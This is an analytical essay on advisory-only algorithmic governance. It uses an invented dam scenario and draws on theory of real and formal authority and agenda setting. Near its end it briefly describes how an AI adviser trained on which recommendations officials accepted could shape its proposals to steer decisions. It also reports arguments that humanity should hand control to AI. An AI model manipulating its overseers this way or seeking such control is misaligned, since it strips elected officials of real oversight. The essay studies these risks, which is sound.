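# Advisory-only algorithmic governance, with edge cases and catastrophes left to elected officials: strengths and weaknesses

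## What advisory-only algorithmic governance is

In advisory-only algorithmic governance, a computer system recommends public decisions and elected politicians make them. The system cannot put its recommendations into effect. This is one form of algorithmic governance, the growing reliance of public decision-making on algorithms, which Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, sees in bureaucratic, legislative and legal decisions. Danaher asks whether that reliance damages the legitimacy of the decisions. The advisory arrangement is one response to that concern, since it uses the computer's analysis but leaves power with people whom voters can remove. Its defenders usually add that elected officials matter most in unusual and dangerous situations, where a computer's recommendations are hardest to trust.

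Governments have started to adopt the idea. The United Arab Emirates approved an AI adviser for its Cabinet in September 2026 (Al Amir, 2026, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*), though voters do not elect its ministers. Albania's government promises that AI will support public purchasing while people continue to make the decisions (Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*).

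### The parts

*Strategies for Integrating AI into State and Local Government Decision Making* (National Academies, 2025) uses the OECD's definition of AI, in which people define objectives and a machine makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of them. This definition includes most of the parts of an advisory arrangement. To produce a recommendation, the system needs data about the situation, an objective (the measure it is to raise or lower), and a way to rank the available options. The arrangement also needs an elected official who decides, and a rule for what reaches that official.

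The ranking can come from an optimiser, a program that searches for the option scoring highest on the stated objective. It can also come from a language model, which writes a ranked list with reasons after staff describe the situation. The language model may have no single score that people can inspect, so its ranking depends on its training and the wording of the request.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated automation into gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, and argued that designers can automate each to a different extent. An advisory system gathers and analyses information and ranks the options, but it does not choose one or carry it out. This still changes the official's job, because people in algorithmic governance often review recommendations rather than generate solutions, as *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (2025)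 observes.

### An invented example: the governor and the dam

Suppose a region has one large dam, with a town of 30,000 people below it. The region, the dam and all the figures here are invented. Each morning a system takes in rain forecasts, the reservoir's level and readings from sensors in the dam, and recommends how much water to release that day. The region's governor, whom voters elect every four years, approves the figure or sets another. Then an engineer moves the gates. If the dam releases too little, the reservoir has no room for a storm. If it releases too much, farms run short in summer. The system looks for the release with the lowest value of

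expected flood damage + *w* × expected cost of water shortage

where *w* is the weight that a euro of shortage carries against a euro of flood damage.

On a routine day in March, the forecast gives a one-in-ten chance of a heavy storm. With a release of 50 cubic metres a second, the storm would do €20 million of damage, so the expected damage is €2 million. The farms would lose nothing. With a release of 80, the storm would do only €4 million of damage (€0.4 million expected), but the farms can expect to lose €1 million in the summer. If *w* is 1, the totals are €2 million for the lower release and €1.4 million for the higher one, so the system recommends 80. If *w* is above 1.6, it recommends 50 from the same data and forecast.

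Hydrologists cannot say what *w* should be, because it is a choice between farmers and townspeople. König and Wenzelburger (2026) argue in *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism* that algorithms optimise a goal somebody has already fixed, while democratic politics is largely about finding out what the goals should be. They think algorithmic systems suit decisions with stable, unambiguous objectives and situations that recur with some regularity. The March release meets both conditions once somebody has set *w*. A governor who lets the software supplier set it has handed over part of the decision before the system makes its first recommendation.

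An edge case is a situation unlike those the system's builders designed it for or trained it on. One occurs on a morning in May. Overnight, water pressure under the dam has risen while the reservoir's level has fallen, although the two have always moved together in nineteen years of records. The cause could be a damaged cable or water flowing through a new path in the rock. The system still recommends a release because nothing in its calculations prevents it from doing so.

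The catastrophe comes in November. After two days of extreme rain, muddy water is coming out at the foot of the dam, and the engineers think the wall may fail by morning. The governor has six hours to decide whether to order an evacuation. If the dam fails while people are in bed, thousands may die. But evacuating means moving a hospital at night in a storm, which will probably kill some patients, and if the dam then holds, fewer residents may leave the next time they are told to.

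### Advisory, split and binding systems

The advisory system has two alternatives. In a split system, the algorithm decides routine cases and refers exceptional ones to people, a step known as escalation. In a binding system, the algorithm's output takes effect unless someone with the power to stop it does.

| | Advisory system | Split system | Binding system |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: routine release | The governor approves the figure or sets another | The gates move without the governor | The gates move unless the governor stops them |
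| May: unfamiliar sensor pattern | The governor decides, with a recommendation in hand | The governor decides, if the referral rule catches the case | The gates move unless the governor stops them |
| November: possible dam failure | The governor decides, with a recommendation in hand | The governor decides, if the referral rule catches the case | The evacuation order goes out, or does not, unless the governor steps in |

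A practical way to tell an advisory system from a binding one is to ask what happens if the governor does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) builds a formal definition on much the same idea. A person is "on the loop" when the process would by default produce a decision without them, and they can only prevent, change or override it. In an advisory system, the human contribution is a necessary part of the decision, so if the governor does nothing, there is no new decision and the floodgates stay at yesterday's setting. That default is not always safe, since yesterday's setting may flood the town in a rising storm.

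The more common vocabulary puts a human in the loop (approving each decision), on the loop (monitoring and stepping in on exceptions) or over the loop (setting objectives and reviewing overall performance). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses these terms and recommends layering the roles by stakes, with a person approving each decision that exceeds a set value or affects vulnerable people. This arrangement is close to a split system. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) adds weaker roles, in which a person only observes the decision or may ask to see it. With so many possible roles, it is hard to tell from the phrase "a human in the loop" alone what the person does, and *Humans in the Loop* (2023), an article in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, calls the usual definition misleading.

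"Leaving edge cases to politicians" is ambiguous in the same way. It can describe an advisory system, in which politicians decide everything but should rely less on the recommendation when the situation is strange. It can also describe a split system, in which politicians decide only the cases that somebody or something refers to them. The governor makes 365 release decisions a year in the first system and perhaps five in the second. The systems also fail differently when nobody recognises the May sensor pattern as odd. In an advisory system the governor still sees it, though it looks like any other morning's figure, while in a split system no one does.

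An advisory system can become a split one without any change in the law. Suppose the governor tires of reviewing the daily figure and tells an aide to sign it unless something looks wrong. The governor keeps formal authority, the legal right to make the final decision. But real authority, meaning effective control over what happens, now lies with the system on most days and with the aide on days when something looks wrong. The EU's Court of Justice addressed a related problem in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which *Constitutive vs. Corrective* cites. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

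Much therefore depends on the rule for which decisions reach the official. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such rule, the Non-Delegable Core. It covers decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. A human must take part directly in making these decisions, and supervising from a distance is not enough. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a more mathematical rule, which shifts authority between AI recommendations and an independently validated process based on measures of uncertainty, instability and consequence. For the dam, a crude version would refer any morning on which the readings differ from past ones by more than a set amount, or on which more than a hundred people are at risk. If the system supplies both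 of those numbers itself, the rule will miss any danger that the system misses.

### Elected officials and everybody else

Most research on how public officials treat algorithmic recommendations concerns judges, caseworkers and civil servants. König and Wenzelburger (2020) found that governments use most of their algorithmic tools at the operative level of administration, where such officials work. In 2018, New Zealand's government listed more than 30 systems, for purposes such as estimating the risk of reoffending and spotting tax fraud. Engin and colleagues report that human oversight has become nominal in some deployments in bail, immigration, welfare and child protection, where unelected people usually handle individual cases.

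An elected governor differs from a caseworker or a judge in ways that could matter. A caseworker handles many similar files and cannot change the objective, and a judge gives reasons that a higher court can examine. The governor fits the daily release in among many unrelated subjects, usually works from a staff summary, and can order a different *w* tomorrow. The governor also has an election to win, and König and Wenzelburger expect politicians to judge evidence partly by whether it suits their ideology and brings them political gains. They retell the case of a data dashboard in Milan that political actors partly interfered with to make the city look good before Expo 2015.

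A politician might defer to an algorithm's advice more than a caseworker would, because the politician knows less about the subject, or less, because rejecting the advice pleases voters. Findings about caseworkers are therefore evidence about politicians only if there is an argument connecting the two.

Engin and colleagues describe a traditional chain of authority that runs from civil servant to minister to parliament to electorate, and they require that it end in a human who can bear responsibility. An appointed dam safety director who answers to a minister would seem to meet that requirement. The stronger claim that the decider should personally hold elected office needs its own defence.

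### Edge cases are not catastrophes

"Edge case" and "catastrophe" describe separate properties of a decision. An edge case is a situation that the system's experience covers poorly. A catastrophic decision is one in which a mistake could cause very large or irreversible harm, even if the situation is familiar.

If the May sensor pattern came from a contractor who plugged two cables into the wrong sockets, it was an edge case with little at stake. The November storm may be one that the system's builders simulated ten thousand times, including the muddy water. Then the case is familiar to the system, and its estimate of the chance of failure could be the best available, while thousands of lives depend on it. November is both an edge case and a catastrophe only if the dam is failing in a way the builders never considered.

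The reasons for wanting a human to decide are different in edge cases and catastrophes. In an edge case, the recommendation may be wrong in a way the system does not detect. In a well-understood catastrophe, the recommendation may be sound, so the argument for leaving the decision to an elected official has to rest on something else, such as who should be accountable for the deaths. The Non-Delegable Core separates two such reasons by listing irreversible consequences first and judgement that nobody can specify beforehand second. The second category is not quite the same as an edge case, because a sensor pattern can be new without raising any moral question.

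Catastrophes also vary in whether recovery is possible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes a severe but recoverable disaster from the permanent loss of the conditions for a viable human future. A burst dam would count as recoverable even if it killed people. An argument about the governor and the dam may not apply to decisions where recovery is impossible, because nobody could learn from the first mistake.

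### Where the positions part

People who agree on these definitions still disagree about whether the governor should have the last word. Four questions divide them.

1. What do officials do with a recommendation once they have it? The governor might check the March figure with care, or might fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. An override, a decision that departs from the recommendation, also helps only if it tends to improve on what it replaces.
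2. Can a system tell when it is out of its depth? A split system depends on this in May, and so does an advisory system if the governor reads closely only when an alert appears.
3. How do politicians decide in catastrophes? The November evacuation calls for a quick choice under uncertainty, by someone who may never have faced one like it and who will carry the blame for a false alarm.
4. Does advisory status last? Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment while people keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. After ten years of good recommendations, the governor's office may have let go of the engineers who could have worked out a release without the system.

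## The case for leaving the final decision to elected officials

Defenders of the advisory arrangement have four main reasons for giving elected officials the last word. Public decisions involve trade-offs between values, which no forecast can settle. Voters can remove a politician but not a model. People should be able to understand what governs them. And an official can refuse a bad recommendation before it does any harm. These reasons are independent, and they do not all support the same arrangement.

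### Trade-offs between values are not predictions

Suppose a storm forces a dam to release more water than the river can carry, and engineers can send the excess into either of two districts. Plan A floods 200 homes worth €400,000 each, a loss of €80 million. Plan B floods 1,000 homes worth €60,000 each, a loss of €60 million. An optimiser minimising property loss picks plan B. Even if the forecast is accurate, the governor may reasonably reject it, because plan B drives five times as many families out of their homes, and people in cheap houses probably have less money to recover with.

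The governor accepts the forecast but rejects the objective. If the objective also included a cost *d* for each household that has to leave, on top of the damage to the building, plan A would cost €80 million + 200*d* and plan B would cost €60 million + 1,000*d*. Plan A is better whenever *d* is above €25,000. No rainfall record or property register contains the value of *d*, so an engineer who puts it at €10,000 and a governor who puts it at €50,000 can agree on all the facts and still choose different plans.

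In *Ruled by robots*, the economists Chugunova and Luhan (2024) draw a similar line between prediction and redistribution. They argue that redistributive decisions have no objectively correct solution because what counts as fair depends on the observer's ideals. Whether to flood one district to spare another is such a decision. The governor may be no wiser than the engineer about *d*, but somebody has to choose it, and voters elected the governor to make such choices.

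One objection is that the governor could set *d* at €50,000 in January and let the optimiser apply it. Defenders can answer that people often don't know how they value a trade-off until they face it, and that the next flood may threaten something nobody thought to price, such as a cemetery. That answer is convincing for unusual cases, but much less so for a trade-off that comes up every week. The argument from values therefore gives elected officials a strong claim to control the objective, but it supports letting them decide individual cases only when those cases raise something the objective leaves out. For the routine March release, a split system would satisfy that argument just as well.

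### Voters can remove a politician but not a model

When Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, acknowledged using AI in his work, critics complained that they "didn't vote for ChatGPT". The Washington Times (2025) agreed, arguing that voters never consented to hand policy decisions to a privately developed tool whose workings they cannot inspect. But Kristersson had only taken advice, and Swedish voters could still hold him responsible for what he did with it. Defenders of advisory systems want to preserve that accountability.

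Political scientists often analyse delegation with principal-agent theory, in which one party (the principal) gives work to another (the agent) that it cannot fully watch. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) applies the theory to AI. Human agents may neglect their work unless they have an incentive to do it well. An AI system has no such self-interest, but its outputs can still differ from what the principal wanted because of biased training data or a badly defined objective. Threatening to dismiss a model does not improve its next recommendation, whereas a governor who fears losing the next election has a reason to read the recommendation before signing it.

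Voters can also remove whoever installed a binding system. If they dislike how it operates the gates, they can elect a governor who promises to switch it off. An advisory system adds an identifiable official who is responsible for each decision. In a binding system, the governor can blame the software, and the supplier can blame the instructions it received. This advantage shrinks if a governor in an advisory system can escape blame by saying "I only followed the model".

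Elections also give voters only crude control over individual decisions. A four-year term contains about 1,460 daily releases, along with everything the governor does about schools and taxes, and each voter judges all of it with one vote. The philosopher Chomanski (2022) points to research on "rational ignorance", which holds that voters have little reason to study policy closely because a single vote is so unlikely to change the result. Few voters will ask about a routine release, but they will ask about a flooded district or a botched evacuation, so the threat of removal mostly affects the dramatic cases that defenders want politicians to handle. Even in those cases, it works only through the governor's fear of what voters will do later, because removing the governor after a flood cannot change the decision that was made.

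### Power must be open to public understanding

Danaher separates two worries about algorithms in government. One is hiddenness, meaning that authorities collect and use people's data without their knowledge or consent. The "threat of algocracy" concerns the other, opacity, meaning that humans cannot follow the reasoning behind the system's output.

The argument is modeled on the philosopher David Estlund's work on epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If we can judge public decisions by their results, and some people know better than others how to get good results, then it seems that those people should rule. Estlund resists this conclusion because a legitimate government must be able to justify its procedures with reasons that citizens can understand, and experts may be unable to give them. Danaher replaces the experts with algorithms and argues as follows.

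1. A legitimate procedure for making public decisions must let people take part in it and comprehend it.
2. The more a government relies on algorithmic systems, the less room people have to do either.
3. Reliance on such systems therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher defends the requirement of participation and comprehension by arguing that legitimacy depends on both results and procedures. A court that mistreated witnesses would not be fully legitimate even if its verdicts were accurate, and neither would a respectful court whose verdicts were reliably terrible. Danaher also thinks that respecting citizens as moral equals requires letting them examine and criticise the factors a system uses, though they need not understand every detail. If software selected people for tax audits, for example, citizens would need to know more than that it looks for likely evaders.

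The claim that algorithms reduce comprehension rests on three observations. Companies and government agencies keep many algorithms secret. Machine-learning systems develop their own rules from data, and their programmers often cannot explain a given output. Engineers also build new algorithms on top of old ones, so the result comes from the interaction of many programs written by many people. Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns goods to any free shelf. The workers know that the arrangement is meant to be efficient, but they could not find anything without the software. Danaher fears that public decisions could gradually come to depend on software in the same way, with each step looking like an improvement.

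Danaher concludes only that legitimacy is under threat. He expects algorithms to improve many public decisions, and perhaps to reduce the bias in some, so he does not recommend dismantling them. He thinks governments face a trade-off between better outcomes and public understanding.

### Two replies, and what they mean for advice

Chomanski first weakens the comprehension requirement so that legitimacy comes in degrees. On this version, a lack of comprehension and participation gives people a reason to think a decision less legitimate, and the government has to justify the loss.

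One of Chomanski's hypothetical examples helps Danaher's case. In it, a city must consult its residents before changing a law, but holds the meeting in a place they can reach only by helicopter. An algorithm that people could understand only after years of expensive training is open to the public in much the same sense. The poor are least able to afford this training, and they are often the people the decisions affect.

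Chomanski replies when he turns from citizens to officials, using the example of Queen Oona, who judges criminal cases. An ideal queen would weigh the evidence carefully and explain her verdicts. The realistic queen is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has lost, and she wants to stay in favour with the nobles. He then gives the realistic queen a sage, who tells her whether the defendant is guilty and how confident the sage is, but never gives reasons. The queen still makes every decision, and independent auditors find that she is more accurate with the advice than without it. Chomanski thinks this is clearly better than letting the realistic queen judge alone, and compares it to computer advice with a human in charge.

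In the next step of the story, Oona develops a knack for judging that she cannot put into words, and becomes more accurate still. Chomanski argues that most people would welcome this, although Oona can no longer explain some of her verdicts. In the last step, the auditors find that the sage alone would be more accurate than the pair, so Oona defers whenever they disagree. If she is as accurate as she was with the knack, and her reasons are equally unavailable, Chomanski sees no ground for accepting the knack and rejecting the deference.

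He adds that real officials are less transparent than the ideal queen. He cites a study of bail hearings in which judges said they considered a defendant's ties to the community, but their decisions mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. Danaher's worry is somewhat weaker if the alternative to an opaque algorithm is a judge whose stated reasons are not the real ones.

This is a good defence of opaque advice on questions of fact, but it relies on measuring Oona's accuracy, which is possible because a defendant either committed the crime or did not. No auditor could find that plan A is more accurate than plan B. The last step is also awkward for anyone who wants the governor to keep the final say, since it leaves Oona's power to decide worthless. If better accuracy justifies opaque advice, it may also justify obeying that advice.

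Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations that rulers owe to the public. Algorithmic decision-makers, in Volkov's view, do not seem to be bound by such obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards for human rulers apply less strongly to them. Volkov concludes that opponents of rule by algorithm need a new basis for their objection.

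Volkov's view has the strange consequence that opacity is a more serious problem for a governor who relies on an opaque adviser than for an algorithm that rules alone. The governor clearly has obligations to the public, including a duty to explain why thousands of people must leave their homes at night. A critic could reply that whoever installed the ruling algorithm had the same duty to explain, and broke it on a larger scale.

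Keeping the algorithm advisory and requiring the governor's signature is not enough to answer Danaher's objection, because his definition of algocracy includes systems that retain human supervision and input. He also doubts that legally requiring humans to review algorithmic decisions would help. Reviewers cannot assess reasoning that no human can interpret. If specialists can interpret it, citizens and courts will depend on them, which brings back the threat of epistocracy.

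An elected governor can decide for a reason of their own, a possibility that Danaher's discussion of review leaves out. "I chose plan A because it displaces fewer families" is a reason that any resident can understand and dispute, even though a model supplied the figures of 200 and 1,000 homes. The November evacuation is a harder case. Suppose the system estimates a 40% chance of dam failure and nobody can explain how it got that figure. The governor can explain why a 40% chance justifies moving a hospital, but can defend the figure itself only by pointing to the system's record. Advisory status therefore answers Danaher's objection when the dispute is about values, but not when the decision depends on an opaque estimate.

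### A recommendation can be refused before it does harm

The last argument is about safety. Suppose 5% of the system's recommendations are bad. If they take effect automatically, 5% of decisions are bad. If an official checks each one independently and misses 20% of the bad ones, that falls to 1% (0.05 × 0.20). If the official carelessly approves 90% of the bad ones, it falls only to 4.5% (0.05 × 0.90). Over a year of daily releases, the system makes about 18 bad recommendations, of which the careful official lets through about four and the careless one about 16.

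It matters that officials can check the system independently. If a broken sensor feeds both the system's calculation and the governor's morning briefing, the governor will probably miss the same error. An engineer who inspects the foot of the dam in person is a much better check, because a fault in the sensor does not affect what the engineer sees.

The calculation also leaves out good recommendations that the official wrongly refuses. The careful official stops bad recommendations that make up 4% of the total. Since 95% of recommendations are good, an official who also refuses more than about 4.2% of the good ones will make more wrong refusals than right ones. The refusals might still be worthwhile, because replacing a good release with a slightly worse one leaves the farmers with somewhat less water, while a single bad release could kill people. Refusal is most valuable when the recommended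 action could do irreversible harm and keeping yesterday's setting is fairly safe, which it may not be in a storm.

A binding system with a veto also lets the governor refuse, but only if the governor notices the problem in time. In either system, refusal comes before any appeal. Wuttke and colleagues worry that AI systems often lack clear ways for people to challenge their decisions. Even a perfect appeals process would come too late for a family whose house has already flooded. How much protection the governor provides depends on whether real officials behave more like the careful official or the careless one, and we cannot work that out by arithmetic.

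### Who holds the position now

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. AI's future, he said, "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would have four guardrails:

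- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham was mainly worried about AI that builds its own successors without human direction, which is very different from a computer advising a minister. His appeal to elected governments resembles the accountability argument, but the guardrails require less human involvement than an advisory system does, because people could also "step in" on a binding system if it had a working stop button.

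The leaders of AI companies argued that same month about a more extreme possibility, that people might hand power to AI altogether. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry shared a "silent consensus" that machines would displace humans as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on 18 November as his own opinion. A week earlier, Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) had described an employee of a large AI lab who saw no alternative to permanent rule by AI once superintelligence arrived and mainly hoped that everyone would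 survive.

The argument became a public dispute on 25 November. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believed humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. As Mills describes their reasoning, once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control is irrational or even unethical. They compare the choice to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less if statistics show the cars are safer.

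Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be comfortable with a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity and "not to robots, not to agents".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei accused the coverage of confusing AI governing society with AI completing a particular task from start to finish. He opposes letting AI govern society, and argued that even if an autocracy made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. His view on tasks is mixed. Constantin (2026), in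 *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, gives driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software as his examples. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as saying that more autonomy for AI in such work is often "clearly desirable" and will save many lives. Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kinds of product.

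Amodei's distinction is easy to apply to some of the dam's decisions. Once the governor has set *w*, calculating the March release looks like a task, while choosing between plans A and B is governing. The November evacuation involves both the task of estimating whether the wall will hold and the governing decision of how many hospital patients to endanger for the sake of the town.

Amodei's earlier remarks are harder to reconcile with leaving catastrophes to politicians. According to Mills, he told *The New York Times* in February that AI should take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though society would need time to adapt. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his previous remarks.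 Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that readers can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

Whatever Amodei privately believes, he, Wang and Altman all publicly reject government by AI, but that does not mean they endorse the advisory arrangement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman wrote with the company's co-founder Greg Brockman, proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. That does not settle who should approve government decisions, and "people" could mean voters, ministers or the companies' own customers. The executives' statements are also better evidence that human control is popular than that it works, because they have products to sell to a nervous public. Mills reports that some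 AI leaders fear talk of a handover will feed a political backlash.

### Whether citizens want a human to decide

The evidence from experiments on public opinion is more complicated. Wuttke and colleagues ran a preregistered survey experiment in the United Kingdom. Participants read descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits or bail risk assessments, handled either by people or with AI. Some descriptions emphasised the AI's efficiency. Others emphasised that nobody could assess its decisions, that the government had become dependent on it, or that citizens could not challenge it.

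The efficient AI raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. When the descriptions emphasized the risks, both fell sharply, and they fell in all three policy areas. Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success", because early gains in efficiency can encourage a government to expand its use of AI before the loss of control becomes obvious.

Chugunova and Luhan found that participants preferred an algorithm to a person as the decision-maker. They recruited 212 people through the University of Hamburg, 98% of them students. Participants earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle, which represented luck, effort and talent respectively. The experimenters put them in pairs and asked each whether an algorithm or an anonymous person should redistribute the pair's earnings. The algorithm imitated the answers of 506 people in Britain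 and Germany. If 76% of those people had left the tokens alone in a given situation, the algorithm had a 76% chance of doing the same.

Participants chose the algorithm 63.25% of the time. In another version, the human decider could see which of two paintings each participant preferred, and so had a possible reason to favour some participants over others. Participants chose the algorithm at a similar rate, 63.89%, so fear of a biased human does not seem to explain why they preferred the algorithm. People who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were somewhat more likely to choose the human.

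Yet participants were slightly happier with decisions that a human had made, even when Chugunova and Luhan took account of what the decision was. They reacted worst to divisions that followed no consistent principle of fairness. The algorithm produced such divisions 13% of the time and the humans 3%, because the algorithm drew its answer for each type of token separately. Settling *d* by surveying the public carries the same risk, since a system can copy popular opinion on every separate question and still reach a combined decision that few people would call fair.

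The Hamburg result conflicts with earlier experiments, summarised by Chugunova and Luhan, in which people readily gave algorithms analytical work but resisted giving them moral decisions. The human in the Hamburg experiment also differed from a governor, being an unelected stranger who had nothing at stake and whom no one could remove. Participants who preferred an algorithm to that stranger might still want an elected governor to choose between plans A and B, or might trust a politician even less.

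Neither experiment tested an elected official who makes the final decision after receiving an algorithm's advice. Chugunova and Luhan deliberately excluded decisions that combine a human with an algorithm, and the British study compared services run by people with services that used AI. Still, the British participants reacted strongly to systems that nobody could assess, reverse or challenge. If a governor makes the final decision, citizens have someone to challenge, but the recommendation is no easier to assess and the government is no less dependent on the system that produced it.

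## The case that the official's final say becomes a formality

Critics of the advisory arrangement accept that the governor signs every decision, but they argue that control can still move to whoever prepares the document. No law has to change, and nobody has to intend it. It is enough for the system to produce recommendations faster than the governor can check them.

### A superior with no time to check

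Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model how a superior can keep formal authority while losing real authority. A superior and a subordinate consider several projects that look identical until somebody studies them. Some would do serious harm, so a superior who has learned nothing will not pick one at random. The superior learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. The model then has three possible outcomes:

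- With probability *E*, the superior knows the projects and picks the best one, whatever the subordinate recommends.
- With probability (1 − *E*)*e*, only the subordinate knows them. The subordinate recommends a personal favourite, and the superior approves it because any other choice might be much worse.
- With probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*), neither knows enough, and nothing changes.

Suppose the governor receives 1,000 recommendations a year, on roads and hospitals as well as the dam, and has time to study 50, so *E* is 0.05. If the advisory system is well informed in 95% of cases, it effectively decides about 90% of the 1,000 (0.95 × 0.95). The governor effectively decides 50, and in nearly 50 others nobody knows enough to act.

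How much the governor loses depends on how closely the adviser's aims match the governor's. Let *B* be the value to the governor of the best project, and α the share of that value the governor can expect from the adviser's favourite. Before subtracting the cost of studying, the governor's expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

A governor who controls a twentieth of the decisions gets 86% of *B* when α is 0.9, but only 32% when α is 0.3. So a governor loses little by handing real authority to a well-matched adviser, but one who rarely checks may not notice a bad match.

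Better advice also gives a governor less reason to check. In the model, the gain from studying a decision is (1 − α*e*)*B*. If α is 0.9 and the system goes from being informed half the time to 95%, that gain falls from 0.55*B* to about 0.15*B*. A sensible governor will therefore read less, even without automation bias.

Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior who starts investigating only after the proposal arrives is more likely to rubber-stamp it when time is short. This is a problem for anyone who wants elected officials to take charge in a catastrophe. The governor has far more reason to study the November evacuation than a routine release, because the stakes are higher, but has only six hours to do it. A governor who had spent a day in the summer learning how dams fail would depend less on the recommendation.

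In the basic model, formal authority is worth nothing to a superior who has learned nothing. Aghion and Tirole mention a variant in which it keeps some value, because one of the serious candidate projects would leave the superior worse off than doing nothing and the superior can verify any evidence the subordinate supplies. The superior can then withhold approval until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out the harmful project. A governor could try the same with a computer adviser, but only if the governor's staff can verify the evidence, as they could with photographs of the dam wall but not with an unexplained 40% chance of failure.

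Aghion and Tirole built the model for human subordinates, who pursue their own careers and comfort. Software has no such interests, but α can still be well below 1 if the supplier chose the objective. They also see a benefit in a superior who seldom interferes, since subordinates work harder when they expect their proposals to survive, but that benefit largely disappears when the subordinate is a program. Human staff may even work less hard as a result. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes work by Athey and colleagues in which people put less effort into gathering information when an AI frequently decides. An organisation may then do better to leave decisions with people, even if the AI predicts more accurately.

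### Choosing from what the adviser offers

A governor who reads every page can still lose control of the outcome if the adviser determines which options are considered. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied this problem in local budgets, such as those that a school board proposes and voters accept or reject. If voters reject the budget, spending goes to a fallback level. In Oregon the law tied that level to what the district had spent in 1916, plus 6% a year. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the proposer, or "agenda setter", wants the largest budget that will pass. The setter can get a larger budget passed when the fallback is worse for voters.

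Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, set out the same logic for presidents and legislatures, and note that it also covers a subordinate who proposes a change to a superior. Suppose the governor wants to spend €40 million a year on flood defences and the region now spends €10 million. The governor judges each option by its distance from 40. The status quo and a budget of 70 are both 30 away, so the governor will accept anything from 10 to 70 if the only alternative is to keep 10. An adviser who wants 100 can propose 70 and get it, leaving the governor no better off. If the region already spent 30, the adviser could get only 50. In general, an official who wants *p* will accept anything from *q* to 2*p* − *q* when the status quo *q* is below *p*.

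The right to amend removes this power, because the governor can cross out 70 and write 40. Seeing more options helps only if one of them is near 40. A choice between 60, 70 and 80 still leaves the governor at least 20 away from the ideal. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) cites research on a related problem, finding that single recommendations can introduce substantial bias when people want different things.

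The governor in an advisory system can always amend a recommendation, but the €70 million proposal comes with a costed plan and the €40 million alternative does not. If nobody can say what €40 million would buy, the governor can realistically choose only between €70 million and €10 million. The choice is harsher at the dam during a storm, when keeping yesterday's gate setting may flood the town and almost any proposed release looks better. One remedy is to improve the fallback. Engineers could calculate a cautious release in advance, and the law could make it the default whenever the governor refuses a recommendation.

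It is less clear that software would behave like Romer and Rosenthal's setter. An optimiser that reported its best option would propose 100, and the governor would refuse. Proposing 70 requires information about what the governor will tolerate. An aide or the supplier could provide it, as could a model trained on which recommendations officials had accepted. Rosenthal (2012) warns in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. The setter model is good evidence against designs that reward a system for getting approval, but weaker evidence against advice in general.

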